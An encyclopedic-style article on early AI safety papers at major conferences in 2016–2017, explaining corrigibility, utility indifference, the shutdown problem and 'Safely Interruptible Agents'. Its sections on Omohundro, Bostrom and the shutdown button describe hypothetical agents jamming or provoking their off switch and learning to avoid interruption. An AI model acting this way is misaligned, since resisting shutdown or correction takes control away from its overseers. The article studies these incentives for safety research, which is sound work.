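# The first long-term AI safety papers at the main AI conferences, 2016–2017

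## Peer review, reinforcement learning and the safety arguments before 2016

In 2016 and 2017 the main conferences in artificial intelligence (AI) accepted a small set of papers that grew out of a long-term worry that people will one day build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. The best known are "Safely Interruptible Agents", "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", "The Off-Switch Game" and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They address narrower questions, such as whether a learning machine will come to avoid its own off switch, and how a machine can work out what a person wants if the person cannot write it down. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had raised such questions years earlier, but mostly in books, institute reports and workshops. Publication at the main conferences was new, and it mattered because computer scientists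 give great weight to where work is published.

### How AI conferences select papers

Computer scientists publish many of their main results at annual conferences rather than in journals. Referees read each paper in full, accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings, and a paper at a leading conference counts in hiring much as a paper in a leading journal does in biology. The annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) cover the whole of AI. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) is smaller and focuses on reasoning with probabilities. Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) is a leading conference on machine learning.

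*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) is the organisers' account of how they chose papers for the conference. There were 2,425 submissions and 3,242 active reviewers. Most papers went to six reviewers, and reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. Each reviewer scored the paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, and had to justify the scores in writing; a 3 meant roughly the top 30% of submissions. After the authors' rebuttal and a discussion among the reviewers, an area chair (a senior researcher in charge of 20 to 30 submissions) made the decision together with a second area chair. The conference accepted 568 papers, or 23%, and the programme chairs picked 45 of those for a talk. None of the four scores measures whether the reviewer shares the authors' fears about the future, so a reviewer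 who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still give a theorem a high mark. An experiment at the 2014 conference had also shown that reviewers disagree with one another a good deal.

The other conferences had similar rules. AUAI, the association that runs UAI, kept authors and reviewers anonymous in 2016 and published every accepted paper in the proceedings. IJCAI's 2017 call for papers lists originality, correctness, clarity, significance and presentation as the criteria, and allows six pages of text.

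Most submissions go to a conference's main track, which takes work on any topic in the field. A special track has its own call for papers on one theme. AAAI (2016) received 2,132 papers, 2,011 for the main track and 121 for three special tracks. In 2017 IJCAI ran a special track on autonomy and invited papers on its benefits and potential risks. This track had the same deadlines and double-blind review as the main track. A paper on AI risk fitted its theme, whereas in the main track such a paper competed with work on search, planning and language processing. Of that year's safety papers, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) appeared in the main track and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) in the autonomy track.

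A workshop is a small specialist meeting alongside the conference. Its organisers choose the papers themselves, usually after a lighter review than the conference's. Workshop papers rank below conference papers, and IJCAI's submission rules reflect this by letting authors resubmit a paper from a workshop without formal proceedings, but not one from a venue that has them.

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

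Most of the papers use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. For example, a delivery robot might start on square 1 of a three-square corridor and move left or right. It earns a reward of 10 on reaching square 3, where the run ends. Every other move earns 0, and moving left from square 1 leaves the robot where it is. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every square, such as "always go right". Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Under "always go right", standing on square 2 is therefore worth 10, and square 1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

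The squares, the moves, the probabilities of where each move leads, the rewards and the discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present square and move. If the robot cannot tell square 1 from square 2 from its camera image, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The robot then has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each square, and update it after every observation.

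Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning a good policy without knowing the MDP in advance. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after action a in state s, and after each move they shift the old estimate some way towards a target. The targets differ:

- Q-learning: the reward just received + 0.9 × the highest Q on the next square
- Sarsa: the reward just received + 0.9 × the Q of the move that the robot actually makes next

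If the table is already correct, going right from square 2 is worth 10 and going left is worth 8.1. The robot moves from square 1 to square 2 and then, as an experiment, goes back. For the move to square 2, Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Sarsa's is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. If a person in the corridor repeatedly turns the robot back at square 2, Sarsa's estimate for going right from square 1 falls, so the interventions affect what the robot learns about the task. Q-learning's estimate doesn't change.

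Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour. Someone who watches a person walk from square 1 to square 3 and stop there will guess that the reward lies on square 3. But a reward of 100 explains the walk as well as a reward of 10, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, because every walk is then equally good. IRL methods therefore need further assumptions, above all about how competently the person pursues her goals.

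### Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned early about machines that, like the corridor robot, pursue whatever goal people give them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines may act too fast for people to intervene, so people should make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until the unsold stock bankrupts its owner. The factory does not resist its owner, who acts too late to stop it. Wiener also pointed out that the checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, so building a machine did not guarantee that people could keep up with it.

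The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added the idea that a machine might resist being switched off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and their goals unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with something like the breadth of human abilities). His best-known example, a chess robot, is in the transcript of a short talk, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it rates its actions by how much chess will follow, it gives a very low rating to any action that lets someone switch it off, and picks actions that prevent this. It doesn't need a built-in fear of death, because it has to survive to play more chess. The argument does require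 a machine that can foresee the shutdown and has some way to stop it, which was beyond any chess program of 2008.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this reasoning into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, and also keeping one's present goals, since an agent with rewritten goals will stop working toward the old ones.

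Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public and drew a much stronger conclusion from it, that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory to examine the reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow found that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving them. This gives Bostrom some support, but it falls well short of showing that catastrophe is the default outcome. The work on off switches needs only the modest premise that an agent with a fixed goal can have a reason to keep people from switching it off.

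None of these arguments had gone through peer review at a general AI conference. Wiener adapted a lecture for *Science*, Omohundro addressed AGI specialists, and Bostrom published his article in *Minds and Machines*, a journal closer to philosophy than to engineering. Technical proposals circulated as institute reports or at AAAI workshops. Recipients of the 2015 safety grants gave short talks on their projects at another AAAI workshop in early 2016.

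### Utility indifference and the shutdown problem

In *Utility indifference*, a report on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong (2010) described a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A capable AI would target the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have nothing to gain by interfering.

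Armstrong then joined three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, to develop the idea. In *Corrigibility*, a paper for an AAAI workshop in Austin, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds only corrigible agents.

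They studied the smallest case, a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The programmers have one such function, Uₙ, for normal work and another, Uₛ, that favours shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into a single function U under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, passes the same behaviour on to any agent it builds, and otherwise maximises Uₙ.

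The obvious mixture uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. It fails when the two branches are worth different amounts. For example, if someone will press the corridor robot's button with probability one half, and normal running is worth 9 and shutdown 1, the robot's expected value is 5. If it can jam the button at a loss of 1, it will do so, because it then gets 8. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the robot does better by provoking a press, if necessary by behaving so badly that people rush to the button.

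Utility indifference adds a correction term f to the shutdown branch:

- If nobody presses the button: U = Uₙ
- If somebody does: U = Uₛ + f(a₁), where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E denotes an expected value. For the corridor robot, f is 9 − 1 = 8, so shutdown now yields 1 + 8 = 9, the same as carrying on. The robot would lose 1 by jamming the button and gain nothing. Because f does not depend on the agent's last action, an agent that observes a press still chooses the action that maximizes Uₛ, which is to shut down. Soares and colleagues proved both properties for their model.

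They also proved that the method fails in two ways. First, an agent that is fully compensated for shutdown will not give up anything, however little, to keep shutdown working. If it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and a version that obeys the stop button takes slightly more effort, it will write the version that does not. Second, before it observes the button, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press it, so it gains by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever the outcome is bad. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the correction term makes the outcome where it is pressed worth just as much.

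Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem open and were sceptical of two simpler remedies. They argued that penalising deception leads the agent to search for a form of manipulation the penalty does not cover. They also argued that an agent uncertain about its own utility function could still be incorrigible. For example, an agent built to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. This second objection is relevant to much of the later work, since uncertainty about the goal became central to "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" and "The Off-Switch Game".

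### What counts as "first"

Twenty-two years before the papers of 2016, AAAI accepted a paper on how to keep machines from doing harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, borrowed Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being and issued "a call to arms" to their colleagues. In their everyday examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files, and a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

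Weld and Etzioni gave the agent's planning program two kinds of constraint. The constraint *dont-disturb* forbids any action that makes a given true condition false. It overrides orders, so an agent that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files must refuse. The constraint *restore* lets the agent change a condition temporarily if it restores it by the end, but orders take precedence over this constraint. Before adding a step to a plan, the program compares the step's effects with every *dont-disturb* constraint. If it finds a conflict, it tries to resolve it, for example by backing up the file first, or drops the step. The comparison is fast, but the method assumes that the agent knows the state of the world completely and that nothing else changes it. Weld and Etzioni called weakening those assumptions the most important open question.

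On a loose definition, the first AI safety paper at a main conference appeared in 1994 or earlier. Weld and Etzioni remarked that the problem becomes more pressing as machines grow more powerful and autonomous. But they analysed accidents with programs that people were about to deploy, and their agent never has a reason to resist its users.

The papers of 2016 and 2017 can be called "first" only under a narrower test, which requires that the authors state a long-term motivation in the paper itself and that the paper passed full peer review at a general AI conference. This excludes *The First Law of Robotics*, which passed full review but states no such motivation, and *Corrigibility*, which states one but appeared only at a workshop. UAI and NIPS count as general conferences here, although their scope is narrower than that of AAAI or IJCAI. Papers in special tracks also count if they received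 full review. A motivation that authors gave only in blog posts or interviews does not count, because reviewers did not have to judge it.

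## The first accepted papers of 2016: learning from biased people and ideal agents

Three papers from the same small group of researchers appeared at the main conferences in 2016 before "Safely Interruptible Agents". One is about how a machine can learn what people want when they act against their own wishes. The other two are purely theoretical and study ideal agents, which no real computer could run exactly.

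### Learning what biased people want

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was presented at AAAI 2016, held in Phoenix, Arizona, from 12 to 17 February. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL methods usually assume that people choose what is best for them apart from random slips. Random slips average out over many observations, but systematic mistakes don't. The paper gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that allows only for random slips will infer that she values smoking, with more confidence after each cigarette. It may also predict her behaviour very well, so accurate predictions don't show that it has inferred her preferences correctly.

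Evans and his co-authors modelled two kinds of systematic mistake. The first is false belief, which might lead someone to walk to a restaurant that has closed. The second is time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later abandoning it. They modelled time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person values $110 tomorrow at $55, so she prefers $100 now. She values $110 in 31 days at $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she takes the $100 after all. The corridor robot never reverses its preference in this way, because with a fixed discount factor each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

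The restaurant example shows this bias on a small map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. Suppose the cafe is worth 19 and a donut 10, again with k = 1. One donut store is 5 steps from the start. The other is 6 steps away, beside the shortest path to the cafe, which is 8 steps away. At the start, the cafe has a discounted value of 19/9 = 2.11 and the nearer donut store 10/6 = 1.67, so Alice sets out for the cafe. After 5 steps, the second donut store is 1 step away, with a discounted value of 10/2 = 5, while the cafe is 3 steps away, with a discounted value of 19/4 = 4.75, so Alice goes into the donut store and eats a donut.

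Economists call an agent like Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth has the same preferences but is "sophisticated", so she foresees hers and takes a 10-step detour that avoids the second donut store. With this detour, the cafe is worth 19/11 = 1.73 to her, still more than the nearer donut store.

An observer sees only the paths. Alice's path fits neither preference if she is perfectly rational, since a donut lover would have gone to the nearer branch and a cafe lover would have walked on. A standard IRL method has to treat it as noise. Evans and colleagues instead described each possible person by what she values, what she believes, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her impatience k and her noise level α. A person picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility), so at α = 0 she acts at random, and as α grows she almost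 always picks the action that looks best to her. The program calculates how probable the observed path is for every combination of the five and multiplies by a prior probability to get a probability for each explanation.

The program infers from Alice's path that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and slightly prefers the cafe. If she is naive, the cafe would have to be worth between 15 and 20 with the numbers above. Below 15 she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store, and above 20 she would have resisted the second one. If Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop, another explanation is that she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations open until further evidence favors one.

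In one case, the program observes three trips by the same person. She eats donuts on two of them and takes the detour to the cafe on the other. The program assigns a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts, and can explain the cafe trip only as an accident.

Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check their true preferences. The researchers therefore compared the program with human judges in three experiments:

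- In the first, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation (Alice) and avoiding it (Beth).
- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier trips. The program and the judges agreed on the three likeliest kinds of explanation. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.
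- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the cafe, against the program's 59%.

The first two experiments give fair evidence that people explain odd choices by bias and ignorance as well as by taste. The third is weak. The paper reports a margin of 7 percentage points, which is already wide enough to include an even split, and if each person gave one answer, the 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points. Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that either the judges or the program is right. Evans and his co-authors listed a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

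Later research has shown how much the method depends on its list of possible biases. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how she makes decisions from her behaviour alone. The restaurant program avoids this by assuming a short list of ways to decide, but a bias missing from the list can still mislead it. Someone who is still learning a task, for instance, makes mistakes that fade with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that some methods of inferring such a person's preferences have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

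*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* comes closest to a long-term motivation in its conclusion, where Evans and colleagues want systems to "*reliably* act in accordance with our preferences and values". Their examples are systems that filter social networks, recommend music and plan travel. They don't discuss machines more capable than people, or loss of control. They went further in the slides for their AAAI talk, where they described helping with high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances as a "long-term goal". The project description on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, includes the question of whether the approach could let an AI "learn the entirety of human values". Neither statement is in the paper, so it does not pass the narrow test for "first".

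### Agents that reason about their equals

The two theoretical papers appeared at UAI in New York in June. The first concerns agents that have to predict other agents as capable as themselves. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict well. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, evidence can't add it.

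In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. They assumed that each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others really use, and plays the best response to her beliefs. They proved that the players then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. For these assumptions to hold, the set of strategies each player considers possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Finding a large set with this property is the grain of truth problem. Researchers knew only toy examples until 2016, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) noted in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

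One toy example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. The list contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about which of these she faces, her best response is also on the list. This can stop being true if tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and Fallenstein worked, gave an example in its announcement, *New paper* (2016). If the opponent probably always defects but may be playing tit for tat, the best plan may be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat. That plan is not on the list, and adding it may require adding another.

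The players can't solve this by simulating each other, because each simulation would have to run another simulation inside it, and neither player would ever finish. Theorists often get past such limits with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. But it can't predict a machine with access to the same oracle, because that machine can look up the prediction and do the opposite.

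A reflective oracle avoids this problem by sometimes answering at random. It answers questions of the form "Does this machine output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the machine may also consult the oracle. If the true probability is above p, the oracle must answer yes, and if it is below p, it must answer no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It has similar freedom with machines that may run for ever. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the rules allow a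 random answer.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had shown in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues described a program that approximates one. The program guesses answers to the first question on a list of all possible questions, then to the first two with more precision, and so on. At each stage it checks the guesses by running the machines for a limited number of steps, and goes back if it finds a conflict. The guesses eventually settle on a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are.

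They then defined their list as every strategy that a program can carry out using random choices and the oracle. This includes all computable strategies. It also includes best responses, because a program can use the oracle to find the better action. Suppose a player values one action at 0.7 and another at 0.5. She can build a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and ask the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes, so she takes the first action. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then a best response.

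The paper calls its results "purely theoretical" and does not mention AI risk. MIRI's announcement is more open about the institute's interest, describing reflective oracles as a tool for studying "generally intelligent agents that can understand and model each other". Reviewers couldn't see the authors' names, so they could judge the paper only as game theory. This paper doesn't pass the narrow test either.

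### Thompson sampling in unknown environments

Even with a grain of truth, players who don't know what game they are in may never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player always repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if both players are Bayesian, each may start with a strong belief that any departure from their routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as their routines earn them something, neither tests this belief, and they never reach an equilibrium.

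Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes an agent explore by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses. Each hypothesis's chance of being drawn equals the probability the agent currently gives it. The agent acts for a while as if the drawn hypothesis were true, updates its probabilities, and draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) let the agent follow each draw long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward ahead. They proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. This holds for any countable list of environments that includes the true one, even if the agent can observe only part of the environment or can never return to an earlier state.

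The guarantee doesn't include a rate, so the learning may take arbitrarily long. It also allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become less and less likely, and the paper includes an example, developed with Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent does keep making them. The paper also proves that the average reward lost per step falls to zero, but only for environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes.

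In their discussion, the authors warn that asymptotic optimality, the property they proved, gives "no incentive to the agent to avoid traps". An agent caught in a trap counts as optimal, because by then all its actions are equally bad. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, in case it contains something valuable. This is clearly relevant to worries about dangerous machines, but the authors present it as a weakness in a mathematical definition. They state no long-term motivation, so this paper fails the narrow test as well.

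Together the two UAI papers show that agents using Thompson sampling over the oracle-based list approach equilibrium in any computable game, even one they don't know at the start. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) credit the 2016 work as the first solution of the grain of truth problem. But they add that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's original version, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game, and they supply the missing proof. Leike and Taylor co-wrote the correction. Researchers still use the construction, for example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own behaviour.

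The Thompson sampling paper won the best student paper award, according to UAI's *Program Overview* (2016). The best paper award went to a paper on causal inference. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Leike had joined by then, announced the student award and noted that the research predated his arrival. In 2017 IJCAI published a short version, *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, in a track for the best papers from sister conferences.

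### The order of the 2016 papers

If a paper needs only a full review and an author interested in the long term to count, the first of 2016 was by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, four months before the UAI papers. The Thompson sampling paper had a full talk at UAI on 26 June. The grain of truth paper followed on 27 June and "Safely Interruptible Agents" on 28 June, each with a short spotlight talk and a poster. The three earlier papers all fail the narrow test, so "Safely Interruptible Agents" is the next candidate.

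## Safely interruptible agents at UAI 2016

"Safely Interruptible Agents" passes the narrow test for "first", although its long-term motivation takes up a single paragraph. Laurent Orseau, of the AI lab Google DeepMind, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed utility indifference. Most of the paper concerns robots that a person sometimes has to stop. Orseau and Armstrong also cite Omohundro and Bostrom for the concern that a "superintelligent" agent may resist being shut down, and offer one of their own theorems as a counterexample. Oxford University's entry for the paper lists it as peer reviewed and gives its acceptance date as 6 May 2016, seven weeks before the conference.

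### The robot that stays indoors

The paper's opening example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, against 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. These interruptions unintentionally give the robot more reason to stay inside and sort.

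The Future of Humanity Institute gave another example in its announcement. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth may switch it off and put it back at its starting point whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody can do this on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to rely on it.

The paper notes in a footnote that deleting every training run that contains an interruption, an obvious remedy, creates a bias of its own. It points to a worked example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, in which action a is worth 0.3 and action b is worth 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.9. Action a leads to a fork with a good branch and a poor one, and someone interrupts the agent every time it enters the poor branch. Deleting those runs leaves only the good branch in the data, so a appears to be worth 0.6. The agent then switches to a, and people have to interrupt it more often than before.

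### Interruptions as part of the agent

Utility indifference pays the agent compensation for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left the rewards alone and overrode the agent's actions instead. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a particular signal by remote control.
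- The bound θₜ is also a number from 0 to 1, and can change with the time step t. The probability of an interruption at step t is θₜ × I.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ chooses the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all motion.

The agent's ordinary policy π is its base policy. The interruption operator INT combines it with the scheme. If h is the history so far and a is an action, the probability that the agent takes a is:

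- INT(π)(a | h) = θₜI(h) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) × π(a | h)

For example, suppose the corridor robot is on square 2 and its base policy is to go right. Someone presses the button, so I = 1, and the interruption policy is to go left. If θₜ = 0.8, the robot goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2.

The bound θₜ is the chance that pressing the button takes effect, not the chance that a person presses it. The designers build θₜ into the agent and have to keep it below 1 while the agent is learning. If they always override the agent in the same place, it never finds out what else it could do there.

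The best policy depends on whether the interruptions belong to the environment or to the agent's policy. If they belong to the environment, half of all trips outside really do end in a shutdown, so staying indoors may be the best policy, and a perfect learner would find it. If they belong to the agent's policy, the task and the best way to do it stay the same. In the paper's words, it then looks as if the agent "decides" on its own to behave differently for a while. The remaining problem is to find a learning method that judges actions by what they would lead to without the override.

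This choice also limits which interruptions the scheme covers. In the warehouse story, a person picks the robot up and carries it inside, moving it in a way none of its own actions could. A learning robot would treat being carried inside as a consequence of going outside. To fit the scheme, the robot would have to drive itself indoors under the interruption policy.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

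A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, even if people have interrupted it often. To define this precisely, Orseau and Armstrong distinguished two policies. The optimal policy, π*, is the best policy for the task without interruptions. The "int-optimal" policy is the base policy that earns the most reward given that interruptions will continue. A learner that maximises the reward it actually receives will tend towards the int-optimal policy, which is why the warehouse robot stays indoors.

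They also needed a standard for successful learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. For example, a robot that breaks its arm in the first hour can never again do as well as one that didn't. They used the standard from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), which compares an agent's performance with the best still achievable from its current situation. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far does. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

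Safe interruptibility applies the same test to an agent with a working button. The agent acts until time t, interruptions included, and this produces a history. If the interruptions then stop for good, the base policy should earn almost as much from that point on as the optimal policy would, and the difference should vanish as t grows.

In symbols, let Vₜ(π, π′) be the value of following π′ from time t onwards, after π has produced the history up to t. A base policy π is strongly safely interruptible if, for every I and every πᴵᴺᵀ, there is a sequence θₜ that tends to 1 such that, with probability 1 and in every environment in the class under study:

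- Vₜ(INT(π), π*) − Vₜ(INT(π), π) → 0

For weak safe interruptibility, only the average of this difference over time has to tend to 0. Because the condition covers every I and every πᴵᴺᵀ, it rules out agents that cope with some kinds of interruption but not others. θₜ must tend to 1, so the button has to become fully reliable in the limit. Without this requirement, designers could meet the definition by setting θₜ to 0 and ignoring the button.

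### A two-state counterexample

A small example shows that the int-optimal policy can fail this test. The discount factor is 0.5 and the agent starts in state 1. In that state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

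The optimal policy is always to take a. Its value depends on whether anyone interrupts:

- Always a, without interruptions: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2
- Always a, with θ = 0.5: at most 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75
- Always b: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The figure of 1.75 is an upper estimate, because it assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the second. It falls as θ rises, reaching 1.5 at θ = 1. So for any θ of at least 0.5, the agent gets more reward by always taking b, and its incentive to do so grows as the button becomes more reliable. Always taking b keeps the agent out of state 2, the only state where anyone can interrupt it.

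If the interruptions stopped, an agent that always takes b would still get a reward of 1.8 per step when it could get 2. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so the average gap is also 0.2, and the int-optimal policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

The optimal policy is trivially safely interruptible because it has nothing left to learn. Engineers could therefore train an agent without interruptions, fix its policy and then add the interruption operator. Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent that keeps learning while people use it is a harder case.

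### Q-learning, Sarsa and a small repair

Q-learning's target uses the best next action, and Sarsa's uses the one that the agent actually takes.

In the two-state example, an interruption forces the Q-learning agent to take b in state 2. The agent lowers its estimate for b in that state, which is correct because b gives a reward of 0 there. Its estimate for a in state 2 stays at 2, and Q-learning uses this estimate to evaluate the actions in state 1. Taking a in state 1 is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while taking b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent correctly chooses a. Interruptions affect how often the agent tries each action, but not what it eventually learns about them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is strongly safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps exploring.

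Sarsa uses the forced action in its target. With θ = 0.5, half of the targets for moving to state 2 contain the low estimate for b, so the estimate for that move settles at 1.75 or less. Staying in state 1 is worth 1.8, so the agent learns to stay there. Sarsa is working as designed, since it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including the interruptions. The paper proves that Sarsa's estimates settle on values that depend on θ and that Sarsa isn't even weakly safely interruptible.

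The repair changes one term. When it computes the target, the modified method, Safe-Sarsa, uses an action a′ drawn from the base policy in place of the action the agent actually took:

- Sarsa: reward + γ × Q(next state, action actually taken)
- Safe-Sarsa: reward + γ × Q(next state, a′), with a′ drawn from the base policy

Here γ is the discount factor. When a person turns the corridor robot back at square 2, Sarsa's target for the move from square 1 is 7.29. Safe-Sarsa instead uses the action the base policy would have taken at square 2. If that action is to go right, the target is 9. The robot still turns back, but the interruption no longer lowers its estimate of the move from square 1. Safe-Sarsa's estimates converge to the same values whatever θ is, so it is strongly safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

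### How fast the button can become reliable

Both positive results require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Over time, θ has to rise to 1 and ε has to fall to 0, because otherwise the base policy would never become optimal. But the agent can't experiment while someone is overriding it, so if ε falls and θ rises too quickly, it may stop experimenting while its estimates are still wrong.

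One schedule that works depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited the state:

- ε = c/√n
- θ = 1 − c′/√n

The constants c and c′ are greater than 0 and at most 1. If there are m actions, the chance that the agent tries a given one on its nth visit is at least (1/m) × ε × (1 − θ) = cc′/(mn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent is guaranteed to try each action infinitely many times. If 1 − θ shrank in proportion to 1/n instead, the terms would shrink like 1/n^1.5 and their sum would be finite, so the guarantee would be lost.

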